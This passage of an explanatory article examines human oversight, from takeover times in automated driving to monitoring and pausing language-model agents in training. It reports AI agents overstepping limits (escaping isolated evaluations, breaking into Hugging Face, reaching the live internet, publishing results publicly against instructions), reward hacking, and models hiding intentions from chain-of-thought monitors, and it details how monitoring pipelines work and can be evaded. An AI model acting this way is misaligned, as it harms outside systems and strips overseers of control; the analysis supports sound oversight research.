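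Even attentive people may look for the wrong sign when deciding whether to intervene. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as each supervised a simulated robot learning three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 2,000 attempts. The researchers used separately trained value estimates to compare the moments when people took over with the rest of the run. The robot's current action was about as good at those moments as at others, but the moments differed in that its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

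A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the interventions in data it had not been fitted to, compared with 45% for a model based on poor individual actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions that the progress model predicted took place, so most of the variation in timing remains unexplained. The progress model's advantage is less surprising because participants were asked to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow. Still, an overseer of the packing arm who reacts mainly to stalls may miss a fast swing towards someone's wrist.

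### Reacting in time

Most of the evidence on reaction time comes from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to steer, brake or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event on the road. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how the average changed when studies compared two conditions directly.

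| Comparison | Change in average takeover time, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 |
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 |

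The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Nearly all of the 129 experiments used simulators, and only five took place in a real car.

The packing arm makes 27 decisions in 2.72 seconds, so a predictor that looks ten steps ahead gives its overseer about one second. In one of the experiments with the fastest reactions, drivers braking for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, about 71% of the reactions came within one second, and 80% came within 1.07 seconds. Those drivers only had to respond to an obvious signal, without working out what was wrong, and the arm would need further time to stop.

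Averages also hide the slow reactions that matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than a study's average, and that the meta-analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) recorded 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, but regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. The same person's timing can also vary from one viewing to the next, as it did for the operators in GAINS.

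A human overseer who reacts quickly may still react poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Even seven seconds may be too short, because drivers given that much time can still have a poor grasp of the situation, according to Liang and colleagues. The studies in their review recommend 5 to 15 seconds of warning. On average, the recommended time is six seconds longer than the driver's reaction time.

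Some cars on the road give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for either warning would almost certainly react too late.

### Choosing a good correction

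A timely intervention can still make matters worse. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the estimated value of the human's action with that of the action the robot would have taken. Across their eight participants, the human's action had the higher value between 51.8% and 69.9% of the time. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human took control.

The researchers also estimated how many steps the robot would need to reach the goal after each human action, relative to the best possible action. The ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations, where the human performed the whole task. Corrections are presumably harder because the human has to take over a movement the robot has begun, from a position the human would have avoided.

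The participants were probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. The value estimates came from a policy with its own way of doing each task, so a human who used a different but workable method could score badly. The participants also had to steer with a limited set of controls while watching two camera views.

The tasks involved no danger either, and preventing an injury may take much less skill than completing a task. If the packing arm is swinging towards a wrist, the overseer only has to press the stop button. But if the arm is already pressing someone's hand against the box, stopping it would leave the hand trapped, and moving it the wrong way would be worse.

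### Can a small constant represent the human?

Proofs about human oversight often replace all these difficulties with an assumption that the overseer rarely fails. A good example is a driving method similar to HACO, which Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) present in *HAIM-DRL*. They assume that at each step, the human fails to stop an unsafe action with a probability of at most $\kappa$, and acts unsafely after taking over with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The expected discounted number of failures $V$ then satisfies

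$$V \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}\,K\right]$$

where $K$ measures the range of actions that the human permits. With their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a human who never makes a mistake after taking over, the limit is $100\,\kappa$.

When $\kappa$ is averaged over all steps, a small value is little evidence that the overseer is reliable. Only 1 in 10,000 of the packing arm's decisions is dangerous, so an overseer who was asleep would have an average $\kappa$ of 0.0001. That overseer would let 3.6 dangerous decisions an hour through, even though the limit of 0.01 discounted failures looks reassuring. With this discount factor, the limit mostly reflects the next ten seconds or so.

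The proof requires the limit to hold in every state, including when the arm is about to hit someone. If the overseer fails to stop 20% of dangerous actions in that state, $\kappa$ is at least 0.2 and the limit on failures rises to 20, too high to be a useful guarantee. The evidence on rare targets and reaction times makes a 20% miss rate quite plausible. The proof also assumes that the agent's probability density for an action never exceeds 1. That is true of probabilities over a fixed list of actions, but a density over continuous steering angles can be much higher.

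*HAIM-DRL* reports about 30 safety violations in 30,000 steps of simulated driving with an expert overseer, or roughly one every two minutes. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods caused about a hundred times as many during their much longer training. But violations were very rare when the expert drove without the agent for an hour to record demonstrations, which suggests that overseeing the agent was harder than driving.

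### When the predictor and the human both fail

Suppose the predictor catches 99% of the packing arm's 3.6 dangers an hour, and the overseer reacts in time to 80% of the alarms for real dangers. If every timely reaction succeeds, the number of dangers left unaverted each hour is

$$3.6 \times (1 - 0.99 \times 0.80) \approx 0.75$$

or one every 80 minutes. The predictor's misses account for only 0.036 of these. A perfect predictor would lower the total to 0.72, whereas an overseer who succeeded 99% of the time would lower it to 0.07.

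An overseer who also watches between alarms might catch some of the dangers that the predictor misses. If the overseer caught 80% of them, only one such danger would get past both in about 139 hours. But this assumes that a danger the predictor misses is no harder for the human to catch than any other, which is unlikely for several reasons:

- They may share a blind spot. If the overseer watches the arm through the same camera as the predictor, neither can see a hand behind the box.
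- A predictor trained on a human's past interventions learns from that human's mistakes, so it may treat the dangers that the human overlooked as normal.
- A sudden danger gives both of them little time.
- The overseer may relax because no alarm has sounded.

If the overseer caught none of the dangers that the predictor missed, one danger would get through every 28 hours, five times as often as if their errors were independent. In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a pedestrian while the operator was relying on it and looking elsewhere.

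### What could make oversight more reliable

Better alarms are the remedy with the most direct evidence. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people reacted faster when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. An overseer could therefore practise before supervising a real robot. Choosing overseers carefully may also help, because in *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the main factor in whether drivers took over without a collision.

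Dewis and colleagues gave everyone the same number of displays and did not test whether breaks help, so their study does not show whether shorter shifts would reduce wandering attention, though this seems likely.

Planted test events have worked in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Each student also completed a version with 50 extra displays, and learned after each extra display whether it had contained a T. About half of the students saw a T in every extra display, and the rest saw one in half of the extra displays. With the extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already add images of fictitious weapons to scans of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their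 performance.

The improvement was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When people searched for two letters, they improved more at finding the one that the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planting drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them search more thoroughly. An overseer who saw many simulated swings towards a wrist might therefore get no better at noticing a trapped finger. Planting would also add work. For one alarm in ten to signal a real or simulated danger, an engineer would have to insert about 36 simulated dangers an hour into the arm's video feed.

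If a second overseer had the same 80% success rate and made independent errors, the packing arm's unaverted dangers would fall from 0.75 to 0.18 an hour. The evidence on pairs is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with a second reader. A second overseer also cannot help if the alarm comes too late for either person to act. Uber had reduced its crews from two operators to one before the Tempe crash.

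An automatic stop removes the human reaction time. If the arm stopped safely at every alarm, only the dangers the predictor missed would get through, about one every 28 hours. But the arm would also stop for a false alarm every ten seconds on average. With the stricter threshold, which gives six false alarms an hour, about 0.5 dangers an hour would get through, still fewer than with the human and the more sensitive predictor.

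These figures were calculated, not measured in tests. Engineers may also weaken an automatic stop because of its false alarms. When Uber's software detected an imminent collision, it held back hard braking for one second because the company was concerned about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving.

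## Overseeing language-model agents during training

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. When developers give the model tools, a program carries out commands in this text, such as running code or opening a web page, and the model reads the result before it continues. The model is then an agent in the same sense as the packing arm, with the text so far as its state and the next tool call as its action.

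In reinforcement learning, developers have many copies of the model attempt a task at once, score each attempt, and make the choices in the better attempts more probable. Each copy samples its tokens at random, so the copies explore different commands for the same task. If one attempt in 100,000 contains a harmful series of commands, a million attempts will include about ten that do. If that series also raises the score, training makes it more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and the agent that learned to die in Road Runner was an early case.

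### Too many actions for a person to approve

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each make a tool call every ten seconds. Together they make 360,000 calls an hour, ten times the number of decisions the packing arm makes. If a person needs ten seconds to judge a call, keeping up would take 1,000 people working without a break. Some calls also take far longer to judge than to make. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code, and concludes that monitoring agents by hand "almost certainly won't scale".

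A program can still block individual actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company uses when testing new models. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

But judging actions one at a time can fail no matter how fast the judge is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company's staff had begun to use. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. In another, staff had told it to post its results only internally, but it spent an hour finding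 a way past restrictions that had made earlier models give up, then published the results on a public site.

In the notation of the 2017 blocker, every action can pass its own test while a monitor $M$ that scores the whole sequence raises an alarm:

$$B(s_k,a_k) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } k \le t, \qquad \text{but} \qquad M(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t) > \tau_M$$

The Road Runner agent found the gap in its blocker only after long training, but a persistent language-model agent can look for such a gap within a single session.

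### What an approval rate reveals

Many AI assistants ask the user for permission before a sensitive action. Neither OpenAI's July post nor Anthropic's August post gives figures for how often people approve these requests, and a high approval rate alone would show little about whether users catch harmful requests. Suppose 2 of every 100 requests are harmful and the user refuses 5, for an approval rate of 95%. The 5 refused requests may include both harmful ones or neither.

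A developer would have to measure the approval rate for harmful requests separately, for instance by planting some, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Even a careful user might approve a series of individually harmless requests that together cause harm. Users also have an incentive to approve requests because they want the task finished.

The same difficulty affects the monitor that OpenAI added for its long-running model. This monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. OpenAI does not report how often users let the model continue, or how often they were right to do so.

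### Stopping sessions, environments and runs

Since people cannot judge every action, they intervene in larger units:

- Ending a *session* stops one copy's attempt at a task.
- Withdrawing an *environment*, which is a set of tasks with its tools and scoring rules, stops the model from learning from it.
- Pausing a *training run* stops all the copies, and with them the learning.
- *Rolling back* a run restores an earlier saved version of the model and discards what it has learned since.

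Developers can roll a language model back to an earlier checkpoint, although they can't reverse an injury at the packing bench this way. Rolling back can remove unwanted behavior the model has learned, but it cannot undo the model's effects on systems outside the training environment.

Developers therefore try to contain the agent first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continuously test whether the isolation holds. Monitoring comes on top of this. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the main stages, as OpenAI presented them in October 2026:

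1. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious, at the price of many false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they do not flag also goes to the next stage.
2. Another language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and can run code to check the evidence.

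The random 5% helps OpenAI discover kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers miss. If a new kind occurs 45 times, the chance that at least one case reaches the second stage is $1 - 0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. Finding a new kind helps improve the monitor, but by then the model has usually misbehaved many times. The most advanced training runs go straight to the second stage because the classifiers are so sensitive.

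Each further stage removes false alarms but can also dismiss a real danger, just as each step of a human overseer's response can fail.

The reviewer reads these runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A harmful action can therefore finish before any monitor reads it, so the isolation has to prevent damage until then.

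In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible default, because overseers who are unsure about an alarm will often dismiss it if they are allowed to. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

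### What developers stopped in 2026

Two sets of incidents in the summer prompted most of the pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests run by a third party. Both companies had intervened for other reasons earlier in the year. The table lists the main interventions.

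| When, and which company | What people noticed | What they stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | Signs of reward hacking in a training run | The run, discarding three days of training | Training from an earlier version, with changed environments |
| April, Anthropic | New environments arriving faster than anyone could vet them | All changes to training environments, for about a month | Flagged environments, once repaired |
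| Before 20 July, OpenAI | Unwanted actions by the long-running model | Staff access to the model | Limited access, with the new monitor |
| July and August, OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | That training, while the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| August, Anthropic | The unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most training, while some environments awaited review or a better classifier |
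| September, OpenAI | An agent in training reaching the live internet | One run, then all training and tool use of the most capable models | Training without internet access |

The first two rows describe problems with training quality, not emergencies. In February, the model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none, and to add many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults, including tasks that were broken or open to reward hacking. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

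Pausing a run has much more serious consequences than a false alarm at the packing bench. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any incident. An overseer with the authority to stop a run therefore has a strong reason to take the time to confirm a problem first.

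### Two and a half hours on 20 September

In the September case, an OpenAI agent was practising searches on an offline copy of the web when it found a way to the live internet and contacted an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to examine it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

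Detection accounted for less than a tenth of the total delay, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped. The person also reacted quickly. Most of the delay came from deciding what to do and then doing it. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier, and if the rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows.

OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

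In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that makes stopping a job much faster. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the software that runs the model checks with this service whether a job may continue before generating any output. Researchers' own code, which changes often, therefore cannot prevent a stop. Once a monitoring system tells the service to stop a job, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If the service breaks down, it refuses every job.

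The 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives. If the service had existed on 20 September and the monitor had sent the instruction itself, it could have saved almost all of the two and a half hours, but it could have saved little if people had still had to agree first. The 1,000 copies in the earlier example could make 3,500 tool calls in 35 seconds, so isolation is still needed to limit the damage.

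### What the model learns from being monitored

OpenAI decided not to train the model from the September incident any further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the reward signal had correctly penalised the model's behaviour. The penalty did not prevent the behaviour, just as penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes in the Atari games.

Penalties can also teach a model to avoid the monitor. Many monitors read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when its researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts" in this text, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intentions. The monitor then loses its best evidence. Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that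 score attempts should therefore not see the reasoning. This can be hard to ensure. Anthropic discovered that some of its runs had trained on the reasoning by accident.

The same risk arises when a monitor ends a session during training and the attempt gets a low score, as it did for the walking robot that was penalised for being rescued. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training to avoid rewarding evasion, but does not explain how. One possibility is to leave stopped attempts out of the training data, though the model would then learn nothing from being stopped.

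Repairing the environments removes the reason to misbehave. To test how much this matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment supports the case for withdrawing faulty environments, but another language model simulated all the tool-call results, so no real system was at risk.

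### What outsiders have checked

Almost all of this evidence comes from the developers. To test the monitor for its long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. But the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay.

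OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In July, the company had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those evaluations. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. Because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one.

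The most direct outside test came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

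Their review covered the monitoring system as it was up to 21 July, before most of the expansion. METR also published a review of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of August, Anthropic was only planning an independent review of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.
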